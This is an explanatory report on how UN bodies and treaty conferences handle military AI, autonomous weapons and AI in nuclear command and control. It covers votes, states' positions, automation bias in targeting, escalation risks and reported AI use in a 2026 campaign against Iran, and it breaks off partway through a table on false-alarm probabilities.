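# United Nations Work on Artificial Intelligence in Military Decisions and Nuclear Weapons

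## Which United Nations bodies deal with military AI, and what can they decide?

The United Nations has no single body for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Its member states discuss the subject in the General Assembly, the Security Council, a disarmament commission, and the conferences of three treaties, each with its own members and decision-making rules. For more than a decade, states have argued about which decisions on the use of force must stay with people, a requirement that diplomats call human control. They have also argued about which body should take up the question. The choice matters because the Assembly can adopt a text over the objections of the largest military powers, while several of the other bodies need those powers' agreement to adopt anything.

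### What the terms mean

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that states have never agreed on a definition of AI. It roughly describes AI as systems that people build and train to learn, predict, solve problems and make decisions in tasks that seem to require something like human intelligence. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term more broadly, for any computing technique that handles problems only human thought could once solve. Both descriptions include programs that sort satellite photographs and programs that steer armed drones. The UN's phrase "AI in the military domain" covers both of these uses and logistics.

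A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human, who formally decides. For example, it might give an officer a ranked list of vehicles to strike, and the officer chooses which, if any, to approve.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents often call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems". States dispute the definition, which would determine which weapons a future treaty covers. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to remove it because the rules might otherwise exclude weapons that only wound people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as selecting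 and engaging them, because they feared it would otherwise include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

Nuclear command, control and communications consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends or withholds orders. Specialists abbreviate it as NC3, as does the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). AI could help interpret radar or satellite data within this system without playing any part in the launch order.

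These definitions separate three problems that people tend to confuse in public debate. When AI advises commanders, a person still decides, but may approve the advice without being able to judge it. When AI selects and attacks targets, no person chooses the particular target, so states have to settle whether the law permits such weapons and within what limits. In nuclear command, AI may produce only a warning or an assessment, but a mistake could contribute to a nuclear war. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support software and would have little to do with missile-warning systems.

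In the General Assembly, the Netherlands and South Korea put forward the resolutions on military AI in general, Austria those on autonomous weapons, and Mexico the one on nuclear command. These three problems overlap in practice. For example, if an officer approves a machine's targets without looking at them, the system differs little from an autonomous weapon.

### The General Assembly and the Security Council

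All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Disarmament texts start in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. States debate and vote on the drafts there each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. The second result rarely differs much from the first. In 2025 the committee approved Mexico's text on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the newsletter of the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. The vote in the full Assembly was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to United Nations records.

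Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly for "important questions", including recommendations on maintaining peace and security, and a simple majority for other questions. *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes the rule only as a simple majority. The difference does not affect the outcome of the votes discussed here, since 118 to 9 meets either threshold (abstentions do not count).

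Such a vote produces a recommendation, which obliges no state to do anything, even if it voted in favour. Six of the nine states that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea) voted against the text on nuclear command, and they broke no rule by carrying on as before. Reaching Critical Will scathingly calls the committee a "resolution-generating machine" that votes on much the same texts every year. The criticism has some merit. In October 2026 the committee approved a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7. Jiji Press (2026) noted in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* that it was the thirty-third year running for such a text.

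The Assembly does, however, have authority over the UN's own staff and calendar. It can order a report from the Secretary-General or convene a meeting, and most of the UN's work on military AI has come about this way. Its first resolution on the subject, 79/239 of December 2024, led to a report by the Secretary-General that concentrated on uses other than autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/58, a year later, led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes these talks as the first of their kind under UN auspices.

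The Security Council is much smaller and has much greater legal power. It has fifteen members, and the Charter obliges every UN member state to carry out its decisions. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The Council held a session on AI and international security on 24 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A paper setting out the purpose of the debate, which the United Nations published with the transcript, invited states to explain how they develop and use AI, including for military purposes.

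Security Council debates are not binding, and the Council seems unlikely to adopt a binding decision on nuclear command. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and four of them, all except China, voted against Mexico's non-binding resolution in the General Assembly. Any of those four could veto a binding version in the Council.

### The bodies that decide by consensus

Under a consensus rule, a text passes without a vote unless a participating state formally objects. One objection is enough to block it, and abstaining does not count as an objection.

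The Disarmament Commission is a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, open to all member states. It discusses a few subjects at length and drafts recommendations, but does not negotiate binding agreements, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports to General Assembly* (2025). It has agreed on few recommendations. On conventional arms, an Indian diplomat quoted in Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?* counted three sets of guidelines, from 1993, 1999 and 2017. In 2026 many states wanted the Commission to work on emerging technologies, but the United States opposed the agenda item, and the Commission met only informally to discuss its working methods. Russia nonetheless proposed the Commission that June as the forum for talks on military AI. Just Security considers the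 proposal "perhaps mischievous", given the likely American objection.

Talks on autonomous weapons take place in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, through separate protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. The CCW has 128 parties. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which has led the work since 2017. Other states and campaign groups can attend the group's meetings, but only the parties can make decisions, and the experts can only recommend. The General Assembly cannot give the parties orders. Austria's 2025 resolution called on them to finish their work, but the First Committee has no part in deciding whether the expert group continues.

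In autumn 2026, states considered autonomous weapons under both voting rules. In October the First Committee approved a resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument on these weapons, but the resolution did not require any state to negotiate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, put the number of states in support at 163. In November the CCW's parties met in Geneva to decide by consensus. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

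Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while military powers including Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. Under the consensus rule, Russia could have blocked an agreement alone.

Consensus has some advantages over majority voting. Many governments regard it as protection for their national security, according to Just Security, whose analysis suggests that a new UN process with a consensus rule might attract the United States and Russia precisely because they could block it. A text adopted by majority vote can be as strong as its supporters like, but the states with the most advanced weapons can ignore it. Bruun and colleagues mention an alternative to both, which is to negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster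 munitions in 2008. Those treaties are legally binding, but only on the states that joined.

### The conferences of the nuclear treaties

The parties to two nuclear weapons treaties hold their own conferences, and the decisions of each conference apply only to that treaty's parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, obliges them to pursue disarmament negotiations, and forbids its other parties to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties normally review the treaty every five years and seek consensus on a final document, but their 2026 conference ended in May without one.

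The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons for the 75 states that have joined it, none of which has any. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the treaty's first review conference, which closed on 4 December 2026, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). Twenty-six states that have signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 others came as observers. The parties called on the nuclear-armed states, which the treaty does not bind, to keep their weapons under human control.

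### The officials and the researchers

UNODA and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) have no decision-making power. UNODA, part of the Secretariat, organised the Geneva talks of June 2026 and was responsible for summarising them for states. UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute in Geneva and opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the same week as the talks.

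The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has influence through the documents that diplomats read before debates. The Secretary-General's yearly survey of military technology, *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), opens with a passage on AI, where three of the four footnotes cite UNIDIR publications.

### Why the subject widened after 2023

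According to Bruun and colleagues, governments mostly discussed military AI as a problem of autonomous weapons until 2023. UNODA notes that the General Assembly first took up military AI as a whole in 2024, after smaller groups of states had begun to discuss it outside the UN.

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a mandate covering lethal autonomous weapons, but armed forces were also using AI for many other purposes. The Secretary-General's survey lists systems that states have already tested or fielded, including self-navigating vehicles, software that sorts intelligence, cyber tools and training simulators. None of these needs to choose a target and attack it, so the group had little to offer on them. The group has also concentrated on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. When states met in New York in May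 2025 for consultations on autonomous weapons, many welcomed the chance to discuss police use and armed groups acquiring such weapons, neither of which fits easily into the CCW talks in Geneva.

In 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which aimed to look beyond autonomous weapons and bring in companies and researchers. South Korea hosted the second in 2024. The two governments then took the subject to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which approved their draft resolution in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft named dangers including arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, and advisory software could contribute to any of them. Unlike the summits, the UN meeting was open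 to every state. The organisers had not invited Russia to REAIM because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia has called the process "destructive".

Just Security connects the wars in Ukraine and Gaza with the closer attention that governance of military AI now receives. This is plausible, but it is hard to judge how much the wars contributed, and the first REAIM summit took place before the war in Gaza began.

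The CCW's experts continued their work on autonomous weapons after the United Nations took up military AI more broadly. The First Committee had already approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2023, as the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports. Diplomats now had two sets of meetings to attend, and the text on nuclear command added another subject in 2025. Just Security warns of "process fatigue", a constraint for governments with only a handful of disarmament specialists.

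### Timeline

- 2016: The parties to the CCW set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.
- 2023: The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit in The Hague.
- Autumn 2023: The First Committee approves its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems.
- December 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain.
- 12–13 May 2025: States hold consultations on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters in New York.
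- 24 September 2025: The Security Council debates AI and international security.
- December 2025: The General Assembly adopts resolutions on AI in nuclear command (80/23), autonomous weapons (80/57) and military AI (80/58).
- May 2026: The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ends without consensus.
- 15–17 June 2026: States hold the first UN exchange on AI in the military domain, in Geneva.
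- October 2026: The First Committee approves a resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons.
- 21 November 2026: The CCW's review conference agrees on a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument.
- 4 December 2026: The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons closes in New York.

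## What dangers does the UN see in AI for command and targeting?

In June 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report (A/80/78) on what governments hope for and fear from military AI. He considered the main challenge to be keeping people responsible and accountable for what armed forces do with it. This is especially difficult with decision-support systems, whose users may have too little time or information to reject a bad target.

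### How the Secretary-General's report came about

In February 2025 UNODA asked every member state for its views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. It printed the replies that arrived by 11 April, which came from 31 states, about one UN member in six, and the European Union. Every nuclear-armed state except the United States and North Korea replied. Egypt was the only African government to reply. The ICRC, a dozen civil society groups, several academic teams and one company, Microsoft, also sent submissions.

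UNODA's staff condensed the governments' replies into a summary of about eight pages, which rarely shows who held which view. Phrases such as "several States" could mean three governments or twenty. The summary is good evidence of what governments say they worry about, but it is weak evidence of how often things go wrong, because the staff collected opinions and did not test software or investigate air strikes.

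Governments named speed as a main advantage of AI, since software can search large amounts of data faster than analysts can. Several states also expected it to make fewer errors. They hoped to use AI to dispose of unexploded bombs, plan supplies, monitor ceasefires and investigate civilian casualties as well.

Speed is also the first danger listed. Military planners describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Governments feared that AI would shorten this cycle and leave people less time to decide. They also feared losing human control over the use of force, trusting software too much, deliberate misuse, and a widening gap between states with and without the technology. Technical problems include biased or poisoned data, errors in selecting targets and dependence on outside suppliers. Several states also worried about AI in nuclear command.

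The European Union pointed out in its reply that fast AI analysis helps officers reach better decisions sooner but also makes it harder for them to exercise judgement.

In his own conclusions, Guterres wrote that reported uses of AI in current wars raised concerns about human control and about fighting in densely populated areas. He called machines with the power and discretion to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He also warned that AI built for civilians was moving into military use, where it is hard to oversee because the same program can serve many purposes. He recommended that states set up a dedicated UN process on military AI, although Russia had opposed creating any new forum.

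### Four views of human control

China, Russia, Switzerland and the ICRC all told UNODA that people must stay in control, but they meant quite different things by it.

China was most concerned about competition between the great powers. It asked them not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI, and warned of an arms race and miscalculation. It wanted people to bear ultimate responsibility and "relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, but did not explain which systems are relevant or what an officer must do to exercise that control. It proposed testing AI systems and managing them in tiers, with each country writing laws to suit its own conditions.

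Russia saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. It argued that automated weapons can be more accurate than people, partly because they avoid mistakes caused by an operator's physical or mental state or "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Several other governments, however, feared that AI would leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning. Russia accepted that humans should control AI-based weapons, but wanted each state to choose its own methods and did not think control had to be direct. It rejected the term "meaningful human control" and considered "predictability" and "explainability" equally out of place in the discussion.

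Switzerland warned that an AI system might recognise an object correctly but lack the understanding of context that the law requires before an attack. It also worried that developers could build permissive readings of the law into the software, such as a broad definition of a lawful target or a high tolerance for civilian deaths. Every unit using the system would then apply those readings, causing far more damage than one officer with the same views. Switzerland wanted "context-appropriate human control and judgment" over critical decisions, and wanted armed forces to revalidate a system whenever they modify it.

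The ICRC argued in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that the existing laws of war place duties on people, so a person has to judge whether each attack is lawful. Commanders may use software to inform that judgement but not to replace it.

Russia and the ICRC describe similar limits on weapons systems, but disagree about whether states should have to adopt them. Russia's examples of control include limits on the types of target and on how long, where and on what scale a system operates. The ICRC wants much the same limits in binding rules on autonomous weapons. Egypt doubted governments' assurances in general, and suggested that some governments might claim in their doctrine to keep control while making their weapons more autonomous for military advantage.

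### From sensor to strike

Following one target through the system makes it easier to see where the dangers arise. Suppose an army is searching an enemy-held town for rocket launchers, and a drone films a lorry parked beside a warehouse.

The software first combines the drone footage with satellite images, phone signals and existing records. One record lists the warehouse as an arms depot, but it is five years old, and nothing in the data shows that a charity now stores food there. The ICRC considers such problems especially serious in war, because each side tries to deceive the other and keeps changing its tactics. Data that accurately described the enemy before the fighting can soon become outdated, and the system may then need retraining. The United Kingdom added in its reply to UNODA that an enemy could deliberately corrupt the data.

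Next, the software compares the lorry with its training images and labels it a rocket launcher, because the lorry is carrying long metal pipes. A second program, which ranks targets, treats the label as correct and moves the warehouse up the list because of the supposed launcher parked outside. The old record and the wrong label now seem to confirm each other. The ICRC warns of such cascades, in which an error in one system spreads through a whole planning process.

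The officer then receives a recommendation with coordinates, a priority and perhaps a choice of weapons. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), a Pentagon official publicly demonstrated this step with Maven, the main American targeting system. The system turned an observed threat into a series of targeting tasks, assessed which forces were available and presented the commander with options. Such a display is convenient, but the officer may not be able to tell from it that one of the records is five years old.

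An officer reviewing the recommendation may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. In the invented case, a recent photograph might show sacks of flour at the warehouse door, and the officer might still trust the label. The ICRC says this tendency is particularly strong under pressure and stress. A person who approves an attack solely because the software recommended it is, in the ICRC's words, a "human rubber stamp".

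Governments and the ICRC explain automation bias somewhat differently, which affects what armies should do about it. In the Secretary-General's report, governments attribute it to poorly trained operators, which suggests that better training would solve it. If stress makes it worse, as the ICRC says, even well-trained officers will remain prone to it, and commanders will also have to give them more time or fewer recommendations. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* adds that analysts need to know when to question the machine's output. They can learn this partly through training, but they also need time to find the answers.

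Finally, the aircraft drops its bomb and kills the people in the food store. The officer relied on the system, the developers never saw the old record, the analyst who entered it was right at the time, and the commander set the pace of work. Russia says responsibility lies with the official who assigns the system its task and orders its use, and that this official must have the knowledge to do so. The ICRC likewise holds the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack accountable for judging whether it is legal. Holding a person responsible is better than blaming a machine, but it does not help much if that person had no realistic chance of discovering the mistake. Serbia told UNODA that algorithms might also give those involved the false impression that they are less responsible.

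The ICRC's preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems address these points of failure. They cover human control and judgement, system design, testing, legal review, limits on operational use, user training, reviews after an attack, and accountability. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that joined it to check whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare are lawful. The ICRC says decision-support software should face the same review if it affects how armed forces use their weapons. This would close a possible gap, because a government might argue that software that only gives advice is not a weapon.

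### What happens when reviews get shorter

Some invented numbers show how volume and review time work together. In both of the operations below, 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong.

| | Slower operation | Faster operation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a day | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Review time for each | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Share of errors that officers catch | Half | A tenth |
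| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 90 |
| Total review time | 2,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

The number of wrong targets that officers approve is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that officers miss. For the slower operation that is 200 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 10, and for the faster one 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 90. The faster operation has five times as many recommendations and a share of missed errors 1.8 times as high, so officers approve nine times as many wrong targets. They also spend half as much total time on reviews.

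A commander would also have a clear reason to prefer the faster operation. If officers approve every correct recommendation, it hits 900 genuine targets a day, compared with 180 for the slower one. But about 9% of the faster operation's approved targets are wrong, compared with about 5% of the slower one's.

Restoring the ten-minute reviews would take about 21 officers a full eight-hour day for every thousand targets, and 50 wrong targets would still get through. The developers could instead improve the software, but they would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 1.1% for one-minute reviews to let through only ten wrong targets.

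A longer review may not catch more errors if the officer only rereads the outdated record that caused the software's mistake. Extra time is mainly useful for checking other sources, such as a new photograph or a report from someone who knows the town.

It is unclear how closely any of these figures match real operations. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, called the time operators have to review targets "exceedingly small" but did not say how long it was. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives a false positive rate of 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, without naming a source.

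### How speed on both sides could escalate a crisis

A mistake about a warehouse can kill the people inside it. A war could also start if one government misjudges what another intends, and this danger grows when both sides use fast systems.

Suppose, in another invented case, that one state moves troops near a border for a yearly exercise. Its neighbour's software, trained on data from earlier wars, classifies the movement as preparation for an attack. The neighbour disperses its aircraft and switches on its air-defence radars, which the first state's software classifies as preparation for a strike. Each government now sees evidence of hostile plans, although the evidence is largely a reaction to its own behaviour. If each expects the other to act within minutes, neither has much time to call and ask what the other is doing.

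Switzerland described the first step of this sequence in its reply to UNODA. It added that when software recommends aggressive action without showing its reasons, a commander must either follow advice that may be wrong or spend critical minutes questioning it. The United Kingdom feared that AI-driven operations would make it harder to judge an adversary's intentions, and that decisions might have to keep pace with machines.

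Austria argued that AI could also help leaders de-escalate a crisis by giving them a more accurate picture of it. In the invented case, a system that recognised the exercise as an annual event would have prevented the whole escalation. Much probably depends on how governments use the time that software saves. They could use it to check and consult, but the ICRC notes that armed forces want these systems largely to act faster than their adversaries, which suggests that many would use the time to move first.

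The Swiss, British and EU replies describe escalation as a possibility and cite no crisis in which it has occurred. According to Klare, many participants at the UN talks in Geneva in June 2026 shared the concern that faster decisions could unintentionally escalate a conflict.

### What is known about recent use

The United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers have publicly confirmed that they used AI in it but have given few details. O'Connor reports that in March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, spoke of a "variety of advanced AI tools" that helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports that a spokesman for the command, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg much the same. Neither man said in these remarks which targets the software had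 proposed or how often it was wrong.

The best-known tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It has since grown into a system that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence to help commanders choose and attack targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed in Iran, and Newsmax reports only that it is assumed to have played a central role in the campaign.

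The more specific claims come from unnamed sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that cites people familiar with the programme. They said that during planning for the strikes, Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help propose hundreds of targets, supply their coordinates and rank them by importance. These claims are plausible because they match what Maven's makers designed it to do, but no official has confirmed them in detail.

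The number of strikes is better established than AI's role in them. O'Connor puts it at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. That averages roughly 430 a day, which fits an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign's pace had steadied.

Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, says the technology lets about 20 people do work that once took 2,000 analysts. Republic World traces this comparison to military exercises before the war, so it may be a poor guide to how many people checked targets in Iran.

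Governments had listed dependence on outside suppliers as a danger, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic illustrates it. Hours before the bombing began, President Donald Trump barred US agencies from using the company's technology and gave them six months to remove it. Anthropic had objected to the use of its model for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to A News, unnamed sources told the Washington Post that the armed forces would keep using Claude until they had a replacement.

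On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Money.bg reports more than 165 deaths. By late November the Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings. Unnamed officials told reporters that an American missile had probably hit the school because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated coordinates. The building had reportedly been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and satellite images showed brightly painted walls.

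If this account is right, the failure began with poor data, like the old warehouse record in the invented case. It is less certain that AI contributed. O'Connor cites media reports that blame over-reliance on AI along with old intelligence and ignored warnings, but outdated coordinates can also mislead a planning team that uses no AI. It would help to know whether Maven recommended the school as a target and whether anybody looked at a recent image before approving the target.

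### Can these systems reduce civilian harm?

Many governments, and to some extent the ICRC, believe that AI could protect civilians. Tired and frightened people make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which investigators blamed on errors by overwhelmed personnel.

The ICRC mentions several ways software could help. In some countries, commanders already use computer estimates of how many civilians an attack might kill. AI could also help them choose a weapon that does less damage to the surroundings, or gather public information about where civilians are sheltering. Developers could build tools specifically to recognise groups of civilians, or the emblems that mark hospitals and ambulances, and warn forces away from them.

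These reasons to think that AI could reduce harm would be more convincing with measurements from actual wars, but governments' replies to UNODA mostly describe what AI could do. Larry Lewis, who advised the US State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that only copies existing procedures would repeat the same error faster.

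*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the Maven software reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and reports that harm increased after American forces introduced it there in December 2017. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the United States keeps secret which strikes the software assisted, and other changes in the campaign could have had the same effect.

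Shabibi also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, he writes that Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had overlooked, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Manson's account is accurate, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. Better detection alone would not have prevented the deaths, and Maven's detection of the vehicle may have contributed to them.

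Even a system that makes each strike safer could increase total harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software halves average civilian deaths per strike but lets an army carry out five times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths would then be two and a half times as high. Feldstein told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, so the number of strikes could well rise. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told the White House that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and the war continued.

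## How could AI affect a decision to use nuclear weapons?

Nuclear-armed states say they do not want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. They have good reason to mean it, since leaders guard this power closely. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority may authorise nuclear use. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025).

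AI is more likely to influence the decision indirectly. Even a president with sole authority to order a launch depends on others to warn of an attack, judge what the warning means and list possible responses. AI could shape all of this while the president still makes the final decision. It could also put outside pressure on a government, for example by helping an enemy find its submarines.

### The functions of nuclear command

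Governments publish little about their nuclear command systems, and they define the term differently. According to Su and colleagues, in China the term mainly refers to software and technical systems, while the American definition ranges from situational awareness to force management. But every nuclear-armed state has to watch for attacks, interpret warnings, advise its leader, send orders and prepare plans.

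Early warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of missile launches and radars that track objects in flight. AI could pick out unusual activity in these data sooner, which might give leaders more time. It could also report a launch that never happened (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Su and colleagues add that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack could lead states to automate more.

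False alarms are most dangerous where a state plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land, a posture known as launch on warning. The United States keeps this option, outside analysts attribute it to Russia, and American officials claim that China may be moving towards it. A leader following such a plan has to act on sensor data alone, before any explosion has confirmed the attack.

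After an alarm, officers have to assess whether the launch is an attack, a test or a rocket carrying a satellite, and they compare the sensor data with intelligence about the other side's intentions. AI could combine these sources, but some of the questions have no technical answer. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024, for instance, requires a judgement about how critical a threat from conventional weapons is. Sensors cannot measure that, so a model's answer would depend on how somebody had defined "critical" beforehand.

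Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, expects a lack of transparency to make officials doubt an AI system in an emergency. This doubt is the opposite of automation bias, but it could also do harm if officers dismissed a correct report that an alarm was false.

AI could advise the leader by summarising the situation, comparing military options and predicting how the enemy would respond to each. It might leave out an option or present a guess too confidently. Su and colleagues warn that automation bias is a danger here too. A leader with only minutes to decide would have little chance to notice the mistake.

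The leader's order must then reach the right units, and nobody else must be able to send one. AI could reroute messages around damaged links or detect intruders in the network. If the AI failed, a genuine order might not arrive, or a unit might accept a forged one. The case for using AI to authenticate orders is weak, because a code either matches or does not, and engineers can test ordinary code-checking software much more thoroughly than a system that learns from data.

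*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a report prepared for an American research institute that concludes Chinese nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. Sending orders directly would speed up a launch, but fewer people could question a mistake.

Nuclear planning takes place mostly in peacetime. In the United States, military commands propose, check and select the targets, and the Secretary of Defense approves the plans. AI could match weapons to targets, choose flight paths, and update the plans when mobile launchers move. Planners usually have time to check the results, so AI is safer to use here than in early warning. But a mistake they miss could stay in the plan for years, and a leader choosing between prepared options in a crisis would probably not find it.

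AI could also steer the weapon itself. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, identifies nuclear command and autonomous nuclear weapons as the two most likely applications of AI. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. A person would presumably order its launch, but it could then travel for a long time in deep water, where radio contact is difficult. If the crisis ended in the meantime, commanders might be unable to recall it. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it flies for about half an hour at most.

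### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet Union's new network of early-warning satellites. Its computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines. Su and colleagues cite the incident as a warning against relying on immature and insufficiently tested systems.

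Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision, all based on information that the computers did not use. He expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it. The ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing.

Petrov controlled no missiles, and the officers above him might have discovered the mistake themselves. He admitted that he had never been certain the alarm was false. His reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles was sensible, but it would have failed if the computers had shown five hundred false launches, or if the United States had actually begun its attack with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. A programmer could easily write Petrov's rule into a warning system, but it would be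 much harder to write a program that recognises when the rule no longer applies.

### Why one alarm proves so little

Developers normally teach a system to recognise something by showing it thousands of examples, but there are almost no examples of nuclear attacks. Missile tests and space launches provide real data on launches, and quiet days provide data on peacetime conditions, but no state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed state. Serious nuclear crises have also been rare, and each had its own causes. Developers can simulate attacks, but a model trained on simulations learns its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

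Because attacks are rare, an alarm is also hard to interpret, even when the sensor is excellent. In an invented example, the chance that an attack is under way at any given assessment is one in a million. The sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack, it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 assessments. If the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, although many people would conclude that an attack was almost certain.

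The probability that an attack occurs and the sensor detects it is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about 0.000001. The probability of a false alarm in peacetime is about 0.0001, so there are about a hundred false alarms for each one caused by an attack. The table shows what would happen over 100 million assessments, 100 of which coincide with an attack.

| What the officers see | Cases with a real attack | Cases without an attack | Chance of attack |
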